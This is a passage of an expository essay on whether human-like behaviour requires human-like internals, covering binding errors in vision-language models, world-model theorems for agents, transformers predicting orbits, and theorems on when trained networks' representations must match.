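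A machine, unlike a person, can be copied to avoid conflict between tasks. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* points out that several copies of a trained network can each do a different task. One copy could name the apple's colour while another pressed the button for the banana. This supports Griffiths, because copying removes the conflict without requiring the network to learn separate codes. But each copy needs its own processing power, which may be scarce in a small device. If the tasks affect one another, the copies also need a coordinator, as Simon argued about the parts of a mind.

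### Losing track of objects

The same kind of interference affects how some AI systems process images. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested models that handle both images and text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even when there were 50 circles. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. People, similarly, notice the green circle at once but have to check the letters one by one, and when they hurry, they make more mistakes as the number of letters grows.

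The models also counted up to five objects well and did much worse from six onwards. People can reliably count between four and six objects at a glance. The models counted better when the objects had different colours and shapes, as one would expect if similar objects interfere with each other. When describing scenes, they made more errors when there were more ways to combine features wrongly. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X.

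Campbell and colleagues attribute these errors to shared codes. With six colours and six letters, a model could have a separate code for each of the 36 combinations, or combine six codes for colour with six for letters. Sharing codes lets the model apply what it learned about red things to a red T, even if its training included no red Ts. But if a red L and a green T are present together, the model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which letter, which psychologists call the binding problem.

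In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for shared codes inside a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The similarities between its internal patterns for different objects had a correlation of 0.93 with those predicted by shared codes, and 0.63 with those predicted by separate codes. When the model searched for an object, its attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target.

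*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many associations 11 language models could keep track of. Adding unrelated text roughly halved the number, and the data didn't settle whether models with a larger capacity were less affected.

### A limit that may bind every general learner

If machines with so few human limits make mistakes like those of hurried people, some limits may apply to any system that generalises. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind. They consider a system that receives two items and then a third, called the probe. To test generalisation, they ask which of the first two is more similar to the probe. To test identification, they make the probe identical to one of the first two and ask which one it matches.

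In the simplest version, the system can detect only whether an item is within a certain distance of the probe. Let b be the fraction of all possible items within that distance.

In the identification test, the correct item is always in range. The other item is also in range with probability b, in which case the system picks at random, so its accuracy is 1 − b/2. In the generalisation test, the system can determine the answer if exactly one item is in range, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it picks at random, so its accuracy is 1/2 + b(1 − b).

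If b is close to 0, the system identifies items perfectly but generalises no better than chance. If b is 1/2, generalisation reaches its maximum of 75%, but identification also falls to 75%. With more items, identification at b = 1/2 falls further, to about 47% for four items and 25% for eight.

Nurisso and colleagues report the same limits in a small trained network, an image-recognition network and current vision-language models. The conflict arises because no physical system can measure similarity with perfect precision. A machine might measure it more precisely than a brain does, however, and the same law would then give the machine a much larger capacity. The result applies only to items that a system handles together, so the system can avoid the problem by taking them one at a time.

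People count objects by moving their attention from one to the next, and a machine can learn to do this too. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to give the number of objects in a picture directly, and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. They trained both on pictures with no more than ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger numbers, while the version that listed the objects still counted well.

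Another model, Molmo, had already learned to list coordinates in this way. Its internal attention moved from object to object in step with the list, although nobody had trained its attention to do this. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with that for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. So the model was keeping its place in an internal sequence.

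This makes the machine's procedure more like a person's, and taking objects one at a time resembles the narrow channel in the workspace argument. But people wrote the lists that the models learned to imitate, so the experiments show that the human solution works in a machine but not whether the limit would lead a machine to find it on its own.

General learners that all face the same limit can still deal with it in different ways, some of them less human. Campbell and colleagues suggest giving a network a separate slot for each object, so that it can process several at once without mixing them up, and they note that this may be possible only in artificial systems. Another solution is to change the images. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) added visual structure to them, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one search task from 0.80 to 0.86. In Campbell and colleagues'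 tests, splitting a puzzle into several images raised GPT-4v's accuracy at listing every object's features from 85% to 100%.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, expect a similar mixture of shared and different structure more generally. A system that recognises cows by the grass around them needs one correction for cows on a beach, another for cows in a barn, and another for each new setting. With enough settings, it would save memory by representing the cow itself. Dittrich and Kinne argue that the need to save memory pushes brains and artificial networks towards similar representations. They attribute some of the remaining differences to resources, since brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, while networks with plenty of computing power can keep many units active.

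They acknowledge that the similarities may have a simpler explanation, since brains and networks deal with similar images and perform similar tasks. To distinguish between the two explanations, they propose varying the range of settings that a network learns from while keeping its architecture fixed.

### A model trained on alien text

The online essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a thought experiment to help separate the influence of a language model's training data from that of its architecture. Aliens train a transformer on their own internet's text. Would it think like the aliens, or like a transformer trained on human text?

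The essay leaves the answer open. If the two transformers resembled each other more than they resembled either species, their common features would probably come from the architecture and the training. If each instead resembled the species whose text it had learned from, the features it shared with that species would come from the data. If people, aliens and both transformers all worked alike, that would suggest there are few ways for a capable mind to work.

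Griffiths's argument makes this result harder to interpret. The aliens might also have short lives, one brain each and no way to share thoughts directly, and their writing would reflect those limits. Both transformers could then have learned similar habits from species that faced similar problems. A better comparison would use data that no living thing produced, such as measurements of the weather.

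The essay itself argues that a model can predict what people write without thinking as they do, just as a programmer can work out what a short program will print without tracing the computer's machine instructions. The essay also cautions that shared mistakes are weak evidence of similar thinking, because two systems of roughly equal ability may both get a hard question wrong for different reasons.

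That warning is fair for overall error rates, but the mistakes about coloured shapes are more informative. Equal ability would not explain why a model can find a green circle among 50 others but not a green L. Imitation is also unlikely to explain the mistakes, because people who describe a picture at leisure seldom report a yellow X that isn't there. Shared codes explain both mistakes, and the tests inside Qwen2.5-VL support that explanation.

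In a comment on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a reader proposed an experiment. Researchers would mechanically generate a complex but partly predictable sequence, then play it to a person as sound and give it to an untrained transformer as tokens. After both had learned from the beginning of the sequence, the researchers would check whether they made prediction errors at the same points in the rest. The essay's author replied that comparing errors would not be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them. The experiment would still be useful, because neither learner could have copied its mistakes from the other.

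## What competent behaviour can be proved to require inside an agent

Experiments on networks show what particular systems happened to learn. A few researchers have tried to prove more generally that any agent that does well enough at enough tasks must contain certain information, however engineers built or trained it.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made a famous early attempt to prove what competent behaviour requires inside an agent in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", since a brain is a regulator that keeps an organism alive, so it would have to model the organism's surroundings.

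In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of a system and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. For example, the weather and a heater determine whether a room is warm or cold. Regulation counts as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which outcome occurred.

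Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators, those that minimise the entropy of outcomes, always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose a heater comes on at random on cool days, and the room is warm 60% of the time over the year. The entropy is 0.97 bits. If the heater came on more often on cool days, so that the room was warm 70% of the time, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. So a regulator can't be the best if its random choices in a given state lead to different outcomes. If they all lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them without changing the result. That leaves a rule with one response for each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

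The rule required by Conant and Ashby's theorem can give the same response to every state. In a room so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, a heater stuck on one setting regulates perfectly and satisfies the theorem, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Good regulation here means low entropy, which requires only a steady outcome, so a room that is always freezing counts as perfectly regulated. Conant and Ashby also point out that a regulator that isn't a model can do just as well, though it is more complicated than necessary.

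The original good regulator paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but readers still dispute whether it proves what its title claims. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says its title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He repairs the theorem by requiring the regulator to store its observations in a limited memory before it receives one of many possible goals. To be ready for any of them, it must keep all the information its observations contain about the system.

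### How an agent's choices reveal its environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also rely on a variety of goals, and they prove much more than Conant and Ashby did. Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities that is accurate to within a stated error.

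The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Real agents sometimes fail, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the maintenance robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

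The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 each time it is pushed and then swings shut. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. After pressing a button, the robot can only keep pushing the door and can't control whether it opens, so its choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely.

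| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | blue |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | blue |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | red |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | red |

The best possible robot switches from blue to red at k = 7. Subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65, close to the true value of 0.7. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The researcher only has to ask the robot which button it would press for each goal, and never has to watch the door. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

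A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, it can choose any alternative that has at least half the chance of the better one. With ten pushes, it might therefore switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. With 100 pushes, the same robot would have to switch between 68 and 72, which narrows the estimate to between 0.675 and 0.715.

Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, where p is the true probability:

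error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, because the robot presses a button once and then, for each push, reaches the door and gets a result. For the best possible robot, the formula guarantees an error of no more than 0.145, which is a rather conservative bound. Halving the guaranteed error requires goals about four times as deep. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the same guarantee requires goals about ten times as deep. So even a poor agent must have an accurate world model if it stays above that low standard on very deep goals.

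### Agents that escape the theorem

An agent that cares only about the next moment doesn't need a world model. Suppose a door has two handles, each of which opens it with the same probability, and the agent's goal is to have the door open at the next step. Always pulling the left handle is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general for goals the agent must achieve immediately.

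Even far-sighted agents can be ignorant of rare events. A door that opens once in 1,000 pushes will probably stay shut for 100 pushes in a row, so a robot whose goals take about that many steps can treat it as permanently locked.

The theorem also depends on competence in the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken belief, the same procedure recovers that belief. A robot that thinks the sticky door opens half the time would switch at k = 5, giving an estimate of 0.45. This version may be more relevant to human-like behaviour, since a machine that behaved like people would also have to make many of their mistakes.

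Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. All of them failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those with 10,000. For the latter, the error fell to 0.031 at depth 200. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model without access to the agent's internals, but not that agents without a built-in model develop one.

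### A table of answers passes too

The procedure uses only the agent's policy, meaning the action it would choose for each goal and history. Two agents with the same policy therefore get the same result, whatever is inside them. One of them could be a lookup table. For the sticky door, it would need only a list of buttons, with blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The table wouldn't contain the number 0.7, but anyone could estimate it from where the list switches from blue to red.

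Unlike Block's store of conversations, a table that satisfies this proof's requirements could easily exist. The proof uses only goals like the one about the door. In an environment with 20 states and five actions there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with 100 pushes the table needs about 200,000 red-or-blue entries. It also needs 400 entries for getting from each state to each other state. The whole table would fit in about 25 kilobytes.

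An agent with less memory could store just the switching point for each combination. That would take about 14,000 bits instead of 200,000, and the list would be a world model in the ordinary sense, with each probability recorded once to roughly the nearest hundredth. So competence alone guarantees that the information is somewhere in the agent, and limited memory favours collecting it in one place.

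Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish how an agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. They also say there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which is true if "model" means information that someone could extract. They argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, but the theorem is compatible with his claim that agents don't need explicit internal representations.

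### What an agent may forget

A robot doesn't need a memory if it can always see everything relevant, but people usually can't, so they need one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of their environment, may choose at random, and only have to do well on average, not on every goal.

Nayebi's agents bet on what will happen. Suppose a robot has seen a guard lock one of two doors and leave. Both doors now look the same. The robot bets on whether the left door will open if pushed. The probability that it opens is 0.9 if the guard locked the right door and 0.1 if the guard locked the left one.

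If the robot's memory is in the same state in both cases, it must bet on the door opening with the same probability, q, in both. It wins with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) in one case and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) in the other. These average 0.5 whatever q is, while a robot that remembered would win 90% of the time. Nayebi measures the shortfall by regret, which is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's success rate to the best possible rate. Here the average regret is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

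Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can confuse histories that call for opposite, confident bets. If the robot's average regret over all its bets is 0.01, it can confuse histories this different in at most about 2% of cases.

The agent can merge other histories. If the door would open with probability 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the right bet is the same after both, and the agent can forget which one occurred. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on all such bets may not reveal the agent's probabilities. A researcher can recover them by also asking the agent to choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true probability.

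A lookup table that used the complete history could also pass this test, because it would never confuse two histories. The theorem limits how much an agent can forget, but it doesn't determine the form in which the agent remembers.

### Modules, moods and matching memories

Nayebi draws several further conclusions about tests with more structure. One is that tests which fall into separate groups require "informational modularity". Suppose some bets are about which door the guard locked and others are about whether the robot's battery is low. An agent with low regret must remember both facts, but it could store them in a single memory with four states, one for each combination. The proof doesn't require separate parts for doors and batteries. The requirement is also weak for rare kinds of test, because a group that makes up 1% of the bets has little effect on average regret.

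Competent behaviour can also require an agent to keep track of lasting conditions. If the same bet is good by day and bad at night, and the robot can't see outside, it has to keep track of whether it is day or night. Nayebi compares such information to emotion because it can affect many decisions at once. The comparison is loose. Sloman thinks emotions interrupt or disturb an agent's control of its attention, but the robot needs only a single remembered bit, which need not do either.

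The conclusion that comes closest to shared cognitive structure is that, under certain conditions, two agents' memory states correspond one to one. Someone who knew the correspondence could work out either agent's memory state from the other's.

The conditions are demanding. Both agents must face the same tests, and their regret must shrink towards zero. Both must also be minimal, remembering only differences that affect confident bets. Finally, for any two histories that differ in a way that matters, at least one test must call for opposite confident bets. This condition fails if the test that most sharply separates two histories calls for confidence after one and uncertainty after the other.

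Under these assumptions, the agents must make every distinction the tests require because their regret is low, and they make no others because they are minimal. They therefore make the same distinctions and can differ only in how they label them.

The correspondence depends partly on both agents being minimal, and people aren't. A person who watched the guard might remember the door and also that he had a limp or was whistling. If a machine remembered only the door, its state would follow from the person's but not the reverse. A person and a machine also rarely face the same range of tests. Even when the correspondence is exact, the two agents can represent the same distinction in entirely different ways. One could write "left" in English while the other stored a pattern of activity in a thousand units, and they could update these records by different procedures. They would then share a set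 of distinctions without being strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense.

Nayebi expects capable agents to develop specialised modules and unified predictive representations, and compares such regularities to the global broadcasting in workspace theories. The proofs support the prediction that these agents will remember what they need for their bets, but don't show that they will have specialised modules or a global broadcast.

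### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

If accurate behaviour always required the same understanding of the world, a network that predicted planets' movements should have learned something like Newton's law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The transformer's predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation.

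Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalised when it learned a new task from a few examples. They trained it on 1% of the true gravitational forces along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. For five different samples of systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. Three left out the distance between the planet and the sun. A simpler method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

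In the original experiment, the network may have had little reason to learn how gravity depends on both masses, because a planet's mass hardly matters beside a sun's. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong law.

These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The network receives data about planets but never acts on them, so it isn't the kind of agent the theorem covers. The world model in the theorem is also only a set of predictions about what happens next, and the network is very good at making those. Newton's law explains those predictions and also covers situations missing from the network's data, such as a planet being pushed. An agent that had to deflect comets would need to predict the effects of pushes, but it still wouldn't have to represent them as Newton did.

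Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the reason the network failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict each bin's position from the network's code for it, they got an R² of only 0.86.

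They trained new transformers on a simpler task, with one planet and ordinary numerical coordinates. They added a little noise to the positions during training so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see, and tested how well a linear formula could predict different quantities from the network's internal activity.

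| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short memory represented the force, much as Newton would, and the one with a long memory represented the ellipse, as Kepler did. Both learned the same task from the same data, but the limit on memory changed which quantities were easiest to find inside them. Their behaviour wasn't identical, because networks given more positions made more accurate predictions.

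If the positions are exact and the sun's gravity is known, two successive positions are in principle enough to calculate both the force and the whole ellipse. Each network could therefore have computed either one, so the amount of information can't explain the difference between them. They differed in which one they made explicit, and neither the theorem of Richens and colleagues nor Nayebi's determines which one that will be.

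Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, and about 90% or more of the networks' preferred moves were legal. When they trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. They also tested whether the networks treated two move sequences alike when the sequences led to the same board and differently when they didn't. The transformer trained on Othello did no better on this test than an untrained one.

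This is roughly what Nayebi's theorem predicts, because the network had kept the distinctions that its task tested. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a player with a small memory would have to distinguish them. A transformer can instead reread the whole list of moves at every turn and work out what it needs for the next move without ever reconstructing the complete board.

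A person and a machine that both handle long, varied tasks well must therefore both have information about how their surroundings respond to their actions, and both must remember past events that change what they should do now. This shared structure is coarse and comes from the tasks and the environment, so any agent that did the same tasks equally well would need it too. The theorems put no further limit on its form. A robot could store its information about the sticky door as a single number, a count of past openings, a list of buttons or a pattern spread across a network, and nobody could tell which from its choices alone.

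## Whether hard tasks leave only one kind of solution

A robot can store its information about a sticky door in many forms partly because the task is so easy. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argued for a contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it and the more alike those systems are. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Primates are also good at recognising objects in natural scenes, so Cao and Yamins expected a network that can do this to resemble a primate's visual system.

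Part of the principle is true by definition. Cao and Yamins count one task as harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second, so the harder task can't have more solutions. But its solutions needn't be more alike. If a machine has to multiply thousand-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones, repeated addition becomes too slow. The method children learn still works, as does the faster one that Karatsuba and Ofman published, and these two methods are no more alike than they were on the easier task. A harder task could even rule out everything except two very different methods. Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution, so experiment or proof has to settle how similar the remaining solutions are.

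### Training networks on harder versions of a task

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks. In one of their four tasks, a network receives several signals that occasionally jump to +1 or −1, and it must keep reporting the value each signal last jumped to. With three signals it must be able to hold any of 8 combinations, and with eight signals any of 256. For each version of a task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting weights until all had about the same error.

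As the number of signals grew, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways. The same happened when the researchers made the other tasks harder, for example by making a network remember a stimulus for longer. Networks trained on harder tasks also behaved more alike on trials longer than any they had trained on. But their connection weights became more different, even after the researchers accounted for units that did the same job in different positions.

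Two of the results fit the principle less well. Larger networks were more alike than smaller ones, in both their activity and their weights. If a shortage of units pushed networks towards one solution, the larger ones should have varied more. Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' representations with a method that ignores linear differences, and task difficulty didn't have the same effect on this comparison as it had on the comparison of changes over time.

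### Two kinds of alignment

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems about layered networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activities, adds an offset, and applies a nonlinearity to the total. The theorems cover ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

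Suppose one network has two units, whose totals are x, an object's distance to the right of centre, and y, its height above centre. A second network has two units whose totals are x + y and x − y. These networks have linear alignment because a linear map turns either pair of totals into the other. For instance, x is half the sum of the second network's totals. They don't have unit-by-unit alignment, which would require each unit in one network to match a unit in the other, up to rescaling.

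Yamins and Nayebi call linear alignment "weak" and unit-by-unit alignment "strong". Both differ from Pylyshyn's weak and strong equivalence, because alignment compares patterns of activity, while Pylyshyn compared outputs and procedures.

### Why the nonlinearity forces units to match

The two networks in the example are no longer linearly aligned after the ReLU, as the table shows for an object at height y = 0.5.

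| x | First network: x after ReLU | Second network: x + y after ReLU | Second network: x − y after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the first network's next layer uses x after ReLU, the second network would have to reproduce that column as a weighted sum of its own two columns plus an offset. The top row requires an offset of 0, and the middle row then requires a weight of 0 on x + y. With those values, the sum in the bottom row is 0, but it should be 0.5.

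The first network's response bends at x = 0, while the second network's responses bend at −0.5 and 0.5. A weighted sum can't move a bend, so if two networks are linearly aligned at both this layer and the next, each bend in one must coincide with a bend in the other. A unit's response bends where its linear total is zero, and two linear totals that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other. The units that produce these bends are therefore the same except for scale.

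This reasoning applies only to units that the network uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its total input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative during the task, and the next layer depends on its output. A unit whose total input is always positive acts linearly, so the network doesn't need its nonlinearity.

Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty for a given layer as m, the smallest number of used units that the layer needs in any network of the same general design that keeps its error below a chosen level. If the layer has d units, their first theorem is:

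share of units that match one to one ≥ m/d

If a task needs 80 of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match. If the task needs only five, it guarantees only 5%, though more may match.

The theorem assumes that the networks are already linearly aligned at two adjacent layers. It therefore shows that a hard task turns a loose resemblance between networks into a close one, not that a hard task makes them alike in the first place. A second version allows for approximate alignment, but the guaranteed share falls as the mismatch grows. How fast it falls depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated, so nobody can yet apply this version to a real pair of networks.

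### How agreement spreads back from the last layer

A second theorem concerns where the linear alignment might come from. It starts from a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues found in image-recognition networks trained from different random weights. The networks were close to linear alignment just before each nonlinearity, much further just after, and close again by the next layer. Researchers call this "zippering" because the networks repeatedly separate and come back together.

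Yamins and Nayebi consider two networks whose last layers are linearly aligned. Each total in the last layer is a weighted sum of the activities one layer back, so the networks are two ways of building the same function out of bent pieces. If neither network has redundant units, each unit adds a bend that no other unit in its network adds. Every bend in one network must then also come from a unit in the other, so the units in the two second-to-last layers pair off. Those layers are therefore aligned too, and the same argument applies layer by layer back towards the input.

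In deep ReLU networks, pairing units is harder because the totals already contain bends from earlier layers, and a single unit can produce bends in several places. Yamins and Nayebi assume that all of one unit's bends match those of a single unit in the other network. They prove that weight settings that violate this assumption or their other technical conditions are rare.

In the exact version, the weights on the matched connections also agree after rescaling. Two such networks would carry out the same steps with the same basic operations, so they would be strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense at the level of individual units. Nayebi earlier proved that the memory states of two minimal agents correspond one to one, but that correspondence could be arbitrarily complicated.

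Real networks agree only approximately, and a small mismatch at the last layer can grow on the way back. The approximate version of the theorem is:

share of units that match ≥ 1 − e² × (L₁² × L₂² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must match to count as matched, where 1 is a perfect match, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back. For example, each layer might have 100 units whose activities vary by about 1, with e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, and a mismatch that doubles at each step.

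| Layers back from the last | Guaranteed share of matching units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | none |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the units could match much more closely than the theorem guarantees. But the theorem gives little assurance about the early layers of a deep network unless mismatches are tiny to begin with or hardly grow from later layers to earlier ones.

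### Transformers

Transformers need separate treatment because each block adds its results to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. In each block, attention heads add information from other tokens, and then an ordinary layer of units transforms what is there and adds the result.

Yamins and Nayebi find that the units in the ordinary layers of two transformers match one to one. Attention heads also match, if no head's job in one model is divided among several heads in the other. The individual numbers in the residual stream need not match, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. An engineer could mix these numbers, for example by replacing x and y with x + y and x − y, and adjust every part that reads from the stream or writes to it, without changing the model's outputs. Kapoor and colleagues compared the residual streams of image transformers,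 which may be why they found little sign of matching axes.

Linear alignment can still spread backwards through the residual stream, but a common component called LayerNorm can stop it. LayerNorm standardises a list of numbers before a block reads it, so adding the same amount to every number doesn't change what the block reads. Yamins and Nayebi construct two blocks whose outputs agree exactly even though no linear map connects their inputs. Their theorem for transformers has to assume that such cases don't occur.

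### What the networks must already have in common

The theorems assume that the two networks already share much of their structure. Both must be layered and use the same nonlinearity, and it must be possible to pair their layers. They can have different numbers of layers and units as long as each step compared has a counterpart and any extra units are idle or redundant. Yamins and Nayebi discuss how to extend the argument to other nonlinearities and to recurrent networks. Neurons send pulses and have many connections running back to earlier stages, so applying the theorems to a brain requires first treating it as a layered network. The theorems would not apply to a program that answered questions by searching a database. They can show that two systems of the same general kind must agree in detail, but not that a system with human-like behaviour must be of that kind.

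The theorems also require more than getting the same answers: the networks must agree at the last layer for every input in a continuous range. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from different random weights produced six networks with two hidden units each, which fell into two families. All six solved the task, but the patterns of similarity inside one family were nearly uncorrelated with those inside the other.

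Two simple solutions can differ in this way. One network computes the difference between the inputs, ignoring its sign. Another adds the inputs and subtracts twice any amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Both give 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible combinations of on and off. If both inputs are half on, however, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 1. They agree on every question in the test but compute different functions, so the second theorem doesn't apply to them.

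This task is very easy, and according to the contravariance principle, a harder one should leave fewer such alternatives. But the theorems don't establish this, because they assume agreement at the last layer. Even two people wouldn't meet that assumption, since they often answer differently, and a machine whose answers merely fall within the human range is even further from meeting it.

### Functions that don't fix their representations

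The theorem about spreading alignment also requires minimal networks, which roughly means networks with no idle or redundant units. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies how much freedom networks have without this condition. It begins with linear networks with one hidden layer, because every set of weights that gives the right outputs can be worked out for them.

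A network with one hidden unit needs two weights whose product is 4 to multiply its input by 4. The table compares three choices of weights for an input of 1, with random noise of variance 0.01 added either to the input or to each weight.

| First weight | Second weight | Average squared error from noise in the input | Average squared error from noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
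| 1 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.16 | 16.00 |

Noise in the input affects all three networks equally, because they compute the same function. Noise in the weights strongly favours two equal weights. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is common in training, does too, because 2² + 2² is less than 1² + 4².

A network with many hidden units has much more freedom. Its hidden layer can mix quantities in any way that the final weights can undo, and can carry irrelevant information that those weights cancel out. For a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that kept the outputs correct while the items' hidden activities, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

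They prove that neither requiring a network to tolerate noise in its input nor requiring it to succeed on new data rules out arbitrary representations of this kind. Requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights does, because the similarities between the items' patterns must then follow the hierarchy. Two networks that both tolerate such noise will therefore have the same similarities between patterns. Their individual units need not match, because rotating all the patterns together changes neither the networks' outputs nor their tolerance of noise.

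None of this contradicts Yamins and Nayebi. A linear network has no bends and therefore no used units, so m is zero and the first theorem guarantees nothing. But the result does weaken the informal case for contravariance, because requiring these networks to succeed on new examples as well doesn't narrow the range of representations they can have, as one might expect it to.

Braun and colleagues then tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. They altered its activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit the network chose for any training image. The theorems don't cover this network, because the researchers preserved only its choice of digit, not the exact totals at the last layer, and because a network with 1,024 units for telling ten digits apart probably has many more than it needs.

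A network with spare units can change greatly on the inside while its outputs stay exactly the same. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of weight changes that preserve a network's function, the effect on hidden activity always consists of adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They separate a network's pattern of similarities into an essential part, which its function depends on, and an auxiliary part, which doesn't affect the output. In one of the small networks described above, they added a unit whose activity nothing else used, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The network's overall pattern of similarities then moved towards that of the other family, though the network still computed its original function. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom.

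Yamins and Nayebi adopt this analysis as part of their own. They argue that their theorems hold for the essential part, but that the auxiliary part can outweigh it in a comparison of two systems.

### Whether brains and large models have units to spare

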